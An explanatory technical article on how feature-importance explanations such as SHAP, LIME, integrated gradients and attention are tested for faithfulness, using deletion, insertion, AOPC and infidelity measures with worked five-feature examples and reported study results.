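# Faithfulness tests for feature-importance explanations, and what they fail to check

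## What does a feature-importance explanation claim, and when is it faithful?

A feature-importance explanation is a list of scores for one prediction of a machine-learning model. Each score indicates how much one feature of the input, such as an applicant's income or a word in a review, pushed the model's output up or down. Developers use these explanations to find out whether a model relies on something it should not, and lenders can use them to explain a refusal to a loan applicant. The scores serve these purposes only if they match what the model does with that input, a property researchers call faithfulness. Faithfulness tests try to measure this property, usually by removing features and recording how the output changes.

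Suppose a model rejects a loan application. The features are the entries on the form. The *model score*, the number the explanation has to account for, could be the log-odds that the applicant will default, so a higher score favours rejection. An explanation might give a recent missed payment a contribution of 0.9, a large card balance 0.6 and ten years in the same job −0.4. This list is an *attribution*, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define as a vector with one signed contribution per feature. The signs depend on which output is explained, so an explanation of approval would reverse all three. The explanation is also local, meaning that it covers only this applicant. Ten years in the same job might contribute nothing to the score of another application.

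In the United States, a creditor that rejects an application must send a notice stating the principal reasons. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), the official interpretation of the rule requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered or scored. The notice names a few factors and need not contain numbers. A lender's software may have chosen those factors because they ranked highest in an attribution.

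### How common methods produce the scores

The *gradient* is the rate at which the model score changes when one feature changes slightly. It can be positive or negative, although some methods keep only its absolute value. It can be zero even for a feature that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-feature model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, even though setting the feature back to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

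Their alternative, *integrated gradients*, averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the actual input, then multiplies each feature's average by the change in that feature. In the one-feature example, the slope is 1 over half the line and 0 over the rest, so the feature gets ½ × 2 = 1, which is the full change in the output. With several features, the scores always add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the actual input and at the reference.

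SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It starts from the model's average output and reveals the features one at a time. Each feature's score is the change in output when that feature is revealed, averaged over every possible order.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced *LIME*. It switches off random subsets of features, records the model's outputs and fits a linear model to them, giving more weight to altered inputs that are closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. In one illustration, a model predicts that a patient has flu; sneezing and a headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. LIME gives weights to at most K features, because hundreds would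 be too many for a person to take in.

Many language models compute *attention weights* while making a prediction, so these weights need no separate calculation. They set how much each word contributes to an internal weighted average. Because the weights are all positive, they cannot mark a word as evidence against the output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, showed that very different weights can give the same prediction. Their recurrent network rated a movie review as negative, with an output of 0.01, and its attention weights highlighted the word "waste". They then constructed weights that highlighted other words, including "was", and the output was still 0.01. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, compared nine explanation methods across six tasks, some of them with transformer models,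 and found that raw attention was among the worst at indicating the direction of a feature's effect.

| Method | Can a score be negative? | Does it leave features out? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Yes, unless the method takes absolute values | No, but a feature that matters can get a zero |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | No |
| SHAP | Yes | No |
| LIME | Yes | Yes, all those beyond the limit K |
| Attention weights | No | No |

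### What a score can mean

An explanation can give a feature a positive score, which means that the feature supports the output, a negative score, which means that it counts against the output, or a score of zero, which means that it has no effect. It can also leave the feature *unscored*, in which case it contains no information about that feature. Few methods use all four options. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen et al., 2022), a review of definitions, notes that some methods assign both positive and negative scores, others assign only non-negative ones, and sparse methods keep only some of the features.

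A score of zero is easy to confuse with no score. LIME limits an explanation to K features by holding all other coefficients at zero. If software stores the result as a full-length list, the list will contain the same zero for a word that has no effect on the model and for a word that narrowly missed being selected. For image classifiers, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest highlighting only the patches with positive weight and greying out the rest. A grey patch may therefore have counted against the label, had no effect, or fallen outside the limit.

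Giving a feature a score of zero is a stronger claim than leaving a factor out of a loan notice. One of the axioms that Sundararajan and colleagues adopt gives a feature a score of zero if the model's function does not depend on it at all. The rules for loan notices forbid a creditor to leave out a principal reason, so a missing factor should be minor, but it may still have had some influence.

A feature's score can be right or wrong in its order (the feature's rank among the others), its size (how much the feature moves the model score) and its sign (the direction of that movement). In the loan example, scores of 90, 60 and −40 would preserve the order and the signs but get every size wrong. Scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 would preserve the order but turn the applicant's steady job into a reason for rejection. Liu and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation needs at least correct sizes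 and signs. Shanklin and colleagues are more permissive, holding that an attribution does not determine how people should read it. One reader may take it as a forecast of how the score will change, another as a ranking, and a third may use only its highest entries. The same attribution can be accurate on one of these readings and inaccurate on another.

Errors of sign matter in practice because methods disagree about signs on real data. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) applied four methods to a single prediction of diabetes by a neural network. SHAP and integrated gradients both gave glucose a positive score, but SHAP gave body mass index a negative score and integrated gradients gave it a positive one. A patient who asked whether their weight had contributed to the prediction would get opposite answers from the two methods.

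### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness, sometimes called fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does on a given input. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers often confuse the two. In their extreme example, a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users do better at their task because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct predictions, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Better user performance is therefore not evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also consider a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation, and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst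 case.

Two rules for testing follow from Jacovi and Goldberg's argument. People should not rate faithfulness by eye, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also should not use human-marked evidence as the standard. If a model makes a mistake for a bad reason, a faithful explanation has to show that reason, and comparing it with what a person would have highlighted would penalise it for doing so. Jacovi and Goldberg also expected that no explanation would ever be perfectly faithful, since any simplification of a complex model loses information, and they asked for tests that measure degrees of faithfulness.

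The distinction still matters for newer systems. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) applies it to language models, whose fluent explanations can persuade readers even when they leave out the computations that influenced the output.

### Why the tests remove features

For most models, nobody knows the correct attribution to test an explanation against, as both Rawal and colleagues and Sarpong and Commey stress. When features interact, a single correct attribution may not exist. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a model that returns the smaller of two numbers. Its output rises from 0 at the reference input (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the feature with the value 1, because that feature is the smaller one all along the straight line between the two inputs and so determines the output. Averaging over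 the orders in which the features can be added gives each feature ½, because neither can raise the output until the other has been added. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer to the other.

By contrast, anyone who can run the model can observe its behaviour. If the missed payment supported the rejection, removing it from the application should lower the score. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise describe heat-maps as claims about which parts of an input matter, which a tester can check by erasing those parts. This evidence is indirect because a model's decision process is not directly observable, so *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* treats all faithfulness tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions.

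Most models accept only complete inputs, so a tester who removes a feature has to replace it with another value, called the *baseline*. Common choices are a black or blurred image, a vector of zeros, a mask token in a text, or the average value in the data. Integrated gradients also needs a baseline, as its reference input, and so do many other methods, because giving a feature credit for an output means comparing that output with what the model would have produced without the feature.

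The loan rules show how much this choice can matter. Shanklin and colleagues report that the official interpretation offers two example methods for finding the principal reasons. The first compares the applicant with the average of applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and the second with the average of all applicants. An income below the first average but above the second would count against the applicant under the first method and in their favour under the second. A researcher cannot decide between the methods by inspecting the model, because the choice depends on which question the explanation is meant to answer.

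The choice of baseline affects attributions even when the model and input stay fixed. Sarpong and Commey use a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each feature ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, because only the second differs from its baseline value. Some baselines suit a given purpose better than others. For medical data, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) treats a counterfactual version of the patient's data without the pathology as the ideal baseline, and reports that attributions gradually worsen as the baseline moves from there towards all zeros.

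### A five-feature example

A model simple enough to have a known answer makes it easier to see what a test detects. The following one has five features, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when removed:

s = 1 + 4A + 2B + 0C − 1D − 3E

The model's score is 3 for the full input, with all five features present, and 1 for the empty input, where every feature is set to its baseline of 0. Since the features do not interact, removing A lowers the score by 4 whatever else is present, and each of the other features also has a fixed effect. The correct attribution is therefore (4, 2, 0, −1, −3), which adds up to 2, the difference between the two model scores. Integrated gradients returns this attribution. So does Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models, which multiplies a feature's coefficient by the difference between its value and the average, if the baseline of 0 replaces the average.

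The scores match the coefficients only because every feature is present. For an input without D, D's correct score would be 0, although its coefficient would still be −1. Rawal and colleagues criticise evaluations that treat a linear model's coefficients as the correct scores for every input.

We will compare the correct attribution with two flawed ones. The *shifted* attribution adds 5 to every score. The *sparse* attribution scores only A and E.

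| Feature | Correct | Shifted | Sparse | Model score if only this feature is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 9 | 4 | −1 |
| B | 2 | 7 | unscored | 1 |
| C | 0 | 5 | unscored | 3 |
| D | −1 | 4 | unscored | 4 |
| E | −3 | 2 | −3 | 6 |

There are two ways to rank the correct scores. The *signed order*, from most positive to most negative, is A, B, C, D, E. The *magnitude order*, which ignores the signs, is A, E, B, D, C.

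The shifted attribution has the same signed order as the correct one and the same gaps between neighbouring scores. It also gives A and B the right sign, but the size of every score is wrong. It shows D and E as supporting the output when they count against it, gives C a score of 5 when C does nothing, and adds up to 27 instead of 2. Both scores in the sparse attribution, for A and E, have the right size and sign. But it doesn't show that B also supports the output or that D counts against it, so a reader could not tell either from C, which the model ignores.

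## How do deletion and insertion tests work?

In a deletion test, a researcher removes the features of an input one at a time, starting with the feature that the attribution ranks highest, and records the model's score after each removal. If the attribution is right about which features support the output, the score should fall quickly. In an insertion test, the researcher starts with every feature at its baseline value and restores the features in the same order, and the score should rise quickly if the attribution is right. Each test produces a curve, which researchers usually summarize by the area under it.

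The procedure has four steps:

1. Rank the features by their scores, from most positive to most negative. (Some researchers rank by absolute value instead.)
2. Record the model score for the starting input, which is the full input in a deletion test and the baseline input in an insertion test.
3. Remove or restore the highest-ranked feature, record the new score, and continue down the ranking until no features are left.
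4. Plot the scores against the fraction of features changed and calculate the area under the curve (AUC). A low area is good for deletion, and a high area is good for insertion.

In the five-feature example, the correct attribution puts the features in the order A, B, C, D, E. The two tests then give these model scores:

| Step | Feature removed or restored | Deletion | Insertion | Sum of the two |
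|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | A | −1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | B | −3 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | C | −3 | 7 | 4 |
| 4 | D | −2 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | E | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives the first and last points half weight, so the area is the weighted sum of the scores divided by the number of steps. The deletion area is (1.5 − 1 − 3 − 3 − 2 + 0.5) / 5 = −1.4, and the insertion area is (0.5 + 5 + 7 + 7 + 6 + 1.5) / 5 = 5.4. The deletion curve rises at the end because D and E had been lowering the score.

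No other order of the five features gives a lower deletion area or a higher insertion area. The reverse order is the worst and swaps the two results, giving 5.4 for deletion and −1.4 for insertion. The shifted attribution ranks the features in the same order as the correct one, so it gets the same curves and the same perfect result.

### From the first 100 blocks to the whole image

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, developed the deletion procedure for images. They wanted an objective way to compare heat-maps, which show an attribution as colours over the pixels. They divided each image into blocks of 9 × 9 pixels, ranked the blocks by the heat-map, and replaced them with random colours in that order, most relevant first. Their summary measure is the *area over the perturbation curve* (AOPC), the average fall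 in the model score:

AOPC = [sum over k = 0, …, L of (score of the original input − score after k removals)] / (L + 1)

They then averaged this over all the images. AOPC measures the area above the deletion curve, so a high score is good. In the five-feature example, the falls are 0, 4, 6, 6, 5 and 2, so the AOPC is 23/6, or about 3.8.

Samek and his co-authors compared three ways of making heat-maps on 5,040 images from each of three datasets. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output backwards through the network's layers, had the highest AOPC on all three. Heat-maps made from gradients did worse than a random order on one dataset. The researchers stopped each run after 100 blocks, or 15.7% of the image, because they were mainly interested in the most relevant regions, so how a heat-map ranked the remaining 84% had no effect on its result.

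Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) added the insertion test in *RISE* and ran both tests until they had changed every pixel. They measured the probability of the predicted class, which keeps the areas under the curves between 0 and 1. In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) give the example of an albatross photograph with a deletion area of 0.27. This means roughly that the test must delete 27% of the pixels before the classifier can't detect the bird at all.

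Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the two tests as an alternative to comparing heat-maps with human-drawn outlines of objects, because a classifier might recognise a car partly by the road beneath it. The tests need only the model and the heat-map.

Much of the work on images still uses these areas as the main measure of faithfulness. *PhaseWin* (2026), which proposes a faster search for important image regions, reports both areas and treats faithfulness as its primary criterion. Details vary between papers and can change whether a high or low area is good. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes or restores 5% of a text's tokens at a time and records how often the model's prediction flips, instead of the probability it gives. A good attribution causes many flips early in a deletion test, so with this measure a high deletion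 area and a low insertion area are good.

### Removing the least relevant features first

Samek and colleagues also tried the reverse order, removing the least relevant blocks first. With a good heat-map, the score should stay high until near the end and then collapse. They proposed the area between this curve and the ordinary deletion curve as another measure, and used it to compare ways of removing image regions.

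Removing the least relevant features first is equivalent to running an insertion test backwards. In the example, removing features in the order E, D, C, B, A gives the scores 3, 6, 7, 7, 5 and 1, which are the insertion scores in reverse. Removing E and D leaves A, B and C, the same features that are present after three insertion steps. *READ* (2026), a study of attribution for video models, leaves out least-relevant-first deletion for this reason. The equivalence holds only if both tests use the same baseline. Petsiuk and his co-authors set deleted pixels to a constant value but inserted pixels into a blurred image, so least-relevant-first deletion with their method would not be the reverse of their insertion test.

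Many papers now subtract the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score. *READ* does this, as does *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), which is about optimising the two areas directly. In the example, the score is 5.4 − (−1.4) = 6.8. This score is the same as the area between curves that Samek and his co-authors proposed, except in how it is divided by the number of steps.

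If the model is additive, meaning that each feature has a fixed effect whatever else is present, combining the tests adds nothing because each curve can be calculated from the other. After any number of steps, the deletion input lacks exactly the features that the insertion input has regained. The deletion score is therefore the full score minus those features' combined effect, and the insertion score is the baseline score plus the same effect. The two scores always add up to 3 + 1 = 4, as the last column of the table shows.

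Interactions between features break this link. Suppose that A and B support the output only when both are present, so that the model becomes

s = 1 + 6AB − 1D − 3E

The full input still scores 3 and the baseline still scores 1. With the order A, B, C, D, E, the deletion scores are now 3, −3, −3, −3, −2 and 1, because removing A alone eliminates the pair's whole contribution. The insertion scores are 1, 1, 7, 7, 6 and 3, because restoring A alone adds nothing. After one step, the two scores add up to −2 instead of 4. The deletion area improves from −1.4 to −1.8 and the insertion area worsens from 5.4 to 4.6, although the ranking has not changed.

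If either of two features were enough by itself, the results would be reversed. Removing one would leave the score unchanged, and restoring one would bring back their whole contribution. A deletion test therefore gives good results early when features work only together, and an insertion test does so when features can replace each other.

A single ranking of features is not enough when an explanation scores pairs of features as well as single ones. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) extended the tests to these explanations in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*. For every number of features k, they look for the sets of k features that the explanation scores highest and lowest, and measure the gap between the model's outputs on the two sets. The highest-scoring set of three may not contain the highest-scoring set of two, because a feature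 may raise the score only when it is paired with a particular other feature.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Researchers who work with text often use a shorter version of these tests. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of language models, defined two measures for a *rationale*, a set of words that an explanation selects as the basis for a prediction:

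- *Comprehensiveness* is the fall in the model score when the rationale is removed from the text. A high value is good, because it suggests that the model relied on those words.
- *Sufficiency* is the fall in the model score when only the rationale is kept. A low value is good, because it suggests that those words are enough for the prediction.

An attribution scores every word, so the researcher has to choose a cut-off. DeYoung and his co-authors took the k highest-scoring words, where k was the average number of words people had marked as evidence in that dataset.

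With k = 2 in the five-feature example, the rationale is A and B. Removing them lowers the score from 3 to −3, so comprehensiveness is 6. Keeping only them raises it from 3 to 7, so sufficiency is −4. A negative sufficiency means the score is higher with the rationale alone than with the whole input. In an additive model, the two measures add up to the difference between the full and baseline scores, here 2, so either measure can be calculated from the other once those scores are known.

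Comprehensiveness depends on a single point of the deletion curve, and sufficiency on a single point of the insertion curve. Swapping A with B, or reordering C, D and E, would not change either measure. To depend less on one cut-off, DeYoung and colleagues also averaged the falls over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, and called the result AOPC after the measure for images. This average still doesn't depend on how an attribution ranks the words in the bottom half.

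They reported the same measures for random scores, because a model that depends on many words will lose confidence whichever words are removed. On FEVER, a dataset of factual claims to check against a text, LIME had an average comprehensiveness of 0.212, while attention weights had 0.037, barely above the 0.034 for random scores. On film reviews, LIME had 0.187 and attention 0.129, but random scores had 0.058, nearly half of attention's result.

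### A reference line for regression

In image classification, removing every pixel usually brings the probability of the predicted class close to zero, so it makes sense to measure the area between the curve and the horizontal axis. But a regression model predicts a quantity such as a house price. Its output for the baseline may be far from zero or almost equal to its output for the actual input, and the baseline may be a real case, such as another house. Hama and colleagues therefore measure the area between the curve and a straight line joining its two ends.

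In the example, the line runs between 3 and 1, so the area under it is 2. On average, the insertion curve is 5.4 − 2 = 3.4 above the line, and the deletion curve is 2 − (−1.4) = 3.4 below it. With this measure, a high value is good in both tests.

The line is a natural reference because a random order has an expected value of zero in an additive model. Each feature is equally likely to come early or late, so on average its effect builds up evenly along the curve. Hama and his co-authors proved that interactions change this. An interaction takes effect in an insertion test only once all its features have been inserted, which tends to happen late in a random order. For a positive interaction of size Δ between two of n features, the expected insertion curve lies below the line by (n + 1)Δ/(6n) on average.

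In the version of the example where A and B work only together, n is 5 and Δ is 6, so a random order scores −1.2 on average for insertion. For deletion it scores +1.2 on average, because removing either A or B removes the whole interaction. An attribution with a deletion score of 1 would look informative but would do worse than a random order does on average.

The two expected values always cancel, however the features interact. This is a good reason to combine the tests, and it gives the difference between the insertion and deletion areas a meaningful zero, as long as both tests use the same baseline. Accordingly, Baniecki and colleagues list a random explanation as scoring 0 on their measure.

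#### When is the Shapley order the best one?

SHAP's order-averaged scores estimate *Shapley values*. Ranking features by their exact Shapley values gives the best results on these tests if the model is additive, because the Shapley values then equal the features' fixed effects. This ranking is also best if the model applies an increasing function to an additive score. Logistic regression does this by adding up the features' effects and converting the sum into a probability. Its probabilities contain interactions of every order, but these do not change the ranking. Integrated gradients also finds the best order for such models if the function is differentiable.

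With other interactions, the Shapley order does not always give the largest area under the insertion curve. Hama and colleagues construct a model with three features whose separate effects are 3, 2 and 1, and in which the first two partly duplicate each other. If having both reduces the score by 1.5, the Shapley calculation subtracts half of that loss from each, giving values of 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Inserting the features in Shapley order gives the scores 0, 3, 3.5 and 4.5. Inserting the third feature before the second gives 0, 3, 4 and 4.5, and therefore a larger area.

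A deletion test on the same model gives the opposite result. The Shapley order gives 4.5, 3, 1 and 0, and the alternative gives 4.5, 3, 2 and 0, so the Shapley order has the smaller area, which is better in a deletion test. The Shapley values are correct by their own definition in both tests. They average over all orders, while a test follows only one, and Hama and his co-authors conclude that when the values and the test disagree, neither is wrong.

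#### Results on houses and particle collisions

Their experiments suggest that this rarely matters much when comparing common methods. They trained a neural network on house prices in Bangalore and tested six attribution methods on 391 houses. The baseline for each house was a similar house with a very different predicted price. For insertion, SHAP scored 0.628, integrated gradients 0.572 and LIME 0.499, in units of ten million rupees. For deletion, SHAP and integrated gradients were nearly equal, at 0.423 and 0.422. The plain gradient scored about −0.1 in both tests, worse than a random order. It does not depend on the baseline, whereas the tests measure the change from one particular baseline to the input.

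They also used a network that predicts the invariant mass from 16 measurements of two electrons after a collision. They paired the 2,000 collisions at random and used each as the other's baseline. A random order then scored 3.8 for insertion and −3.8 for deletion. The two scores sum to zero, as the theory requires, and they differ from zero because of interactions among the measurements.

SHAP scored 30.4 for insertion and 11.8 for deletion on these pairs. The authors attribute the gap to the range of the predictions, which never fall below zero but can rise very high, so an insertion curve has more room to climb than a deletion curve has to fall. Across individual cases, the correlation between SHAP's insertion and deletion scores was 0.82 when each baseline was a similar collision with a different predicted mass, but −0.28 with random pairs. The result of one test may therefore be a poor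 guide to the result of the other.

### Why raw scores cannot be compared across models

Researchers also use these measures to compare how faithfully different models can be explained. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025) found eleven studies at leading conferences and journals that compared AOPC scores across models. They argue that such comparisons can be misleading, because the highest and lowest scores any ranking could get depend on the model and the input.

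They demonstrate this with four small models, each of which has four features and outputs 1 when all are present. In their version of AOPC, the researcher removes every feature in turn and averages how far the output has fallen after each removal, leaving out the initial zero before anything is removed. Comprehensiveness is the AOPC when the highest-ranked features are removed first, and sufficiency is the AOPC when the lowest-ranked are removed first. The lowest possible AOPC is therefore also the best possible sufficiency.

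| Model | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| Adds four features with weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Adds four features with weights 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Gives 0.7 if either of one pair is present, plus 0.3 if either of another pair is | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| Gives 0.7 if both of one pair are present, plus 0.3 if both of another pair are | 0.65 | 0.925 |

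The correct attributions for the two additive models are their weights. These attributions are perfectly faithful, yet comprehensiveness is 0.75 for one model and 0.90 for the other, only because the second model concentrates its weight on one feature. Of the last two models, even the worst possible ranking for the one that needs both members of a pair scores 0.65, which is higher than the best possible ranking for the one that needs either member.

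Edin and colleagues propose to rescale each score by its own limits:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

A comprehensiveness value of 1 then means that no ranking could have scored higher on that model and input. The correct attributions for both additive models score 1. The correct attribution in the five-feature example also scores 1, because its AOPC of 4.6 is the highest possible.

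The limits are hard to find because an exact search has to consider every order of the features, and twelve features already have 479 million orders. For longer inputs, Edin and his co-authors use *beam search*, which builds up orders one feature at a time and keeps only the B most promising at each stage. They run it once for the upper limit and once for the lower, and double B until the limits stop changing. Ordinary AOPC needs one run of the model per feature, whereas beam search needs about B times the square of the number of features. With B = 5, a text of 100 features took about a minute on one graphics processor, and a text of 512 tokens took about ten. B = 5 was enough for four of their five datasets. On the fifth, a collection of news articles called AG-News, the limits became stable only with B = 1,000. The researchers suspect that some words there matter only in combination, so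 a search with a small B misses them.

They tested twelve language models and eight attribution methods. On short restaurant and business reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. Normalisation often changed which models appeared most faithful, but it mostly preserved the order of the attribution methods within a model. They measured the agreement between the rankings before and after normalisation with Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings. For comprehensiveness on AG-News, it was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. For sufficiency on longer reviews, it was 0.47 for models and 0.97 for methods. The one exception among the ten comparisons was sufficiency on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, where the ranking of models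 did not change and the agreement for methods was 0.86.

The method rankings are stable partly because the limits are fixed for a given input and model, so rescaling cannot change which attribution scores higher on that input. It can still change how methods rank on their average scores over many inputs, because inputs with a narrow range between their limits gain influence. Edin and his co-authors therefore consider the extra computation unnecessary for ranking methods on one model, but they caution that they have not tested enough models and tasks to rule out exceptions.

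Some differences between models remained after normalisation. On the longer reviews, the best attribution method had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for one model and 0.44 for another trained on the same data. The researchers suggest that the second model combines words in ways that violate the assumptions of current attribution methods, such as the assumption that features act independently, but they have not examined the model's internal workings to check.

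## Which tests use the size of the scores as well as their order?

Deletion and insertion tests use an attribution only to decide which feature to remove or restore next. In the five-feature example, scores of 4 for A and 2 for B produce the same curve as scores of 4 and 3.9, although 3.9 is almost twice B's real effect. *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme case. Scores of (1, 2, 3) and (1, 1.1, 100) lead to the same deletion result, although only the second list makes the third feature nearly the only one that counts.

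Tests that use the sizes treat the scores as predictions. A score of 2 for B predicts that removing B will lower the model score by 2, and the sum of several scores predicts the effect of removing those features together. The researcher compares these predictions with what the model does. To see how sensitive each test is, we add an *overstated* attribution, (4, 3.9, 0, −1, −3), to the example. It is correct except for the score of B.

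### Correlation between predicted and observed changes

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, noticed that which attribution method does best can depend on how many features a test removes. They compared integrated gradients with occlusion, which scores each pixel by how much the output falls when that pixel alone is set to zero. On an image of a handwritten zero, removing pixels in occlusion's order changed the output faster at first, but the order from integrated gradients did better after about 20 pixels. They suggested that occlusion better describes single features, while integrated gradients better describes many features together.

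This led them to define a separate property for each number of features n. An attribution satisfies *Sensitivity-n* if, for every set S of n features,

sum of the scores in S = score of the full input − score with S removed

Occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-1 by construction. Integrated gradients satisfies Sensitivity-n when n is the total number of features, because its scores add up to the difference between the full and baseline outputs. Ancona and his co-authors proved that none of the five methods they studied satisfies Sensitivity-n for every n unless the model behaves linearly. The version of the example in which A and B work only together shows why. Removing either or both lowers the model's score by 6. Sensitivity-1 therefore requires A and B to have importance scores of 6 each, but Sensitivity-2 requires the two to add up to 6.

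Since exact equality is usually impossible, they measured how closely the two sides of the equation move together. For each n, they drew 100 random sets of n features and calculated the Pearson correlation between the summed scores and the observed falls. This correlation is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. They averaged it over a thousand inputs and repeated this for values of n up to about 80% of the features. In all their experiments, occlusion's correlation fell steadily as n grew. With a shallow network that classified film reviews, every method had a correlation close to 1 at almost every n, which suggests that each word contributed independently of its context.

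*Faithfulness correlation*, from Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, is the same calculation for a single subset size:

faithfulness correlation = corr over random sets S of size n (sum of the scores in S, score of the full input − score with S at baseline)

Researchers still use this test. *H-Sets* (2026), which proposes a way to find groups of interacting pixels, reports it using the average score of each subset instead of the sum. This doesn't change the correlation when all subsets are the same size.

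In the five-feature example, the correct attribution has a correlation of 1 and the overstated one, B, has 0.97, so the error in B lowers the result only slightly. In an additive model, these values are the same for any n from 1 to 4. The correlation also doesn't depend on the overall scale of the scores, so multiplying every correct score by ten still gives 1. Adding 5 to every correct score also gives 1, because the sum for each subset rises by the same 5n.

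### Infidelity measures the size of the error

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced the correlation with an average squared error, partly because it is easier to optimise:

infidelity = average over I of [I·φ − (s(x) − s(x − I))]²

Here x is the input, s is the model score and φ is the attribution. I is a *perturbation*, a list of the amounts by which each feature changes, drawn at random from a distribution that the researcher chooses. The product I·φ multiplies each feature's attribution score by the change in that feature and adds up the results, which gives the predicted fall in the model score. The expression in round brackets is the observed fall. Low infidelity is good because it means the predicted and observed falls are close.

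Suppose that each perturbation removes one of the five features, with equal probability:

| Feature removed | Observed fall | Predicted by correct | Predicted by overstated | Predicted by shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3.9 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −1 | 4 |
| E | −3 | −3 | −3 | 2 |
| **Infidelity** | | **0** | **0.72** | **25** |

The shifted attribution, which had perfect results on deletion, insertion and correlation, is wrong by 5 on every feature and so has an infidelity of 5² = 25. Multiplying the correct scores by ten gives an infidelity of 486.

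These numbers mean little without the perturbation distribution. If each perturbation removes two features, the shifted attribution is wrong by 10 each time and its infidelity is 100. If the only perturbation removes all five, its infidelity is 625. Removing all five is also a very weak test, because any attribution that adds up to 2 gets a perfect result, including the correct scores in reverse order, (−3, −1, 0, 2, 4).

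Yeh and colleagues list other options, including random subsets, several baselines, and a baseline with random noise added. For images, they recommend removing square patches, because neighbouring pixels still reveal most of what a single missing pixel showed.

#### The perturbation influences which method wins

A formula gives the attribution with the lowest infidelity for any perturbation distribution. Sarpong and Commey describe it as a generalised least-squares solution, meaning the linear model that best fits the observed changes. Yeh and colleagues showed that several familiar methods are optimal for particular perturbations. The gradient is optimal for tiny changes to one feature, and occlusion is optimal for setting one feature to zero. Shapley values are optimal for removing random subsets of features, if the probability of each subset follows a particular formula.

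The choice of perturbation may therefore decide which explanation does best. In the version of the example where A and B have an effect only together, removing one feature at a time favours the occlusion scores (6, 6, 0, −1, −3), which have an infidelity of 0, over the Shapley values (3, 3, 0, −1, −3), which have an infidelity of 3.6. Removing all five features at once favours the Shapley values, which then have an infidelity of 0, while the occlusion scores have 36.

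Many researchers add random noise instead of removing features. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a variant of integrated gradients, estimates infidelity from 50 Gaussian perturbations per image, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Sarpong and Commey point out that Gaussian perturbations test robustness to noise, whereas sparse ones test the removal of features. The two can disagree completely, as in Sundararajan and colleagues' one-feature example, where the gradient is 0 although the feature matters. Under slight noise, the gradient has a perfect infidelity of 0. If the perturbation sets the feature to 0, its infidelity is 1, because the gradient predicts no change and the output falls by 1.

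The units of the scores matter too. The formula multiplies each score by a change in the feature, so the score should be a rate, such as the change in default risk per thousand dollars of income. SHAP and integrated gradients give total contributions, which already include the size of the change. Yeh and colleagues advise comparing the two kinds of score separately. The distinction doesn't matter in the five-feature example because every feature changes by 1.

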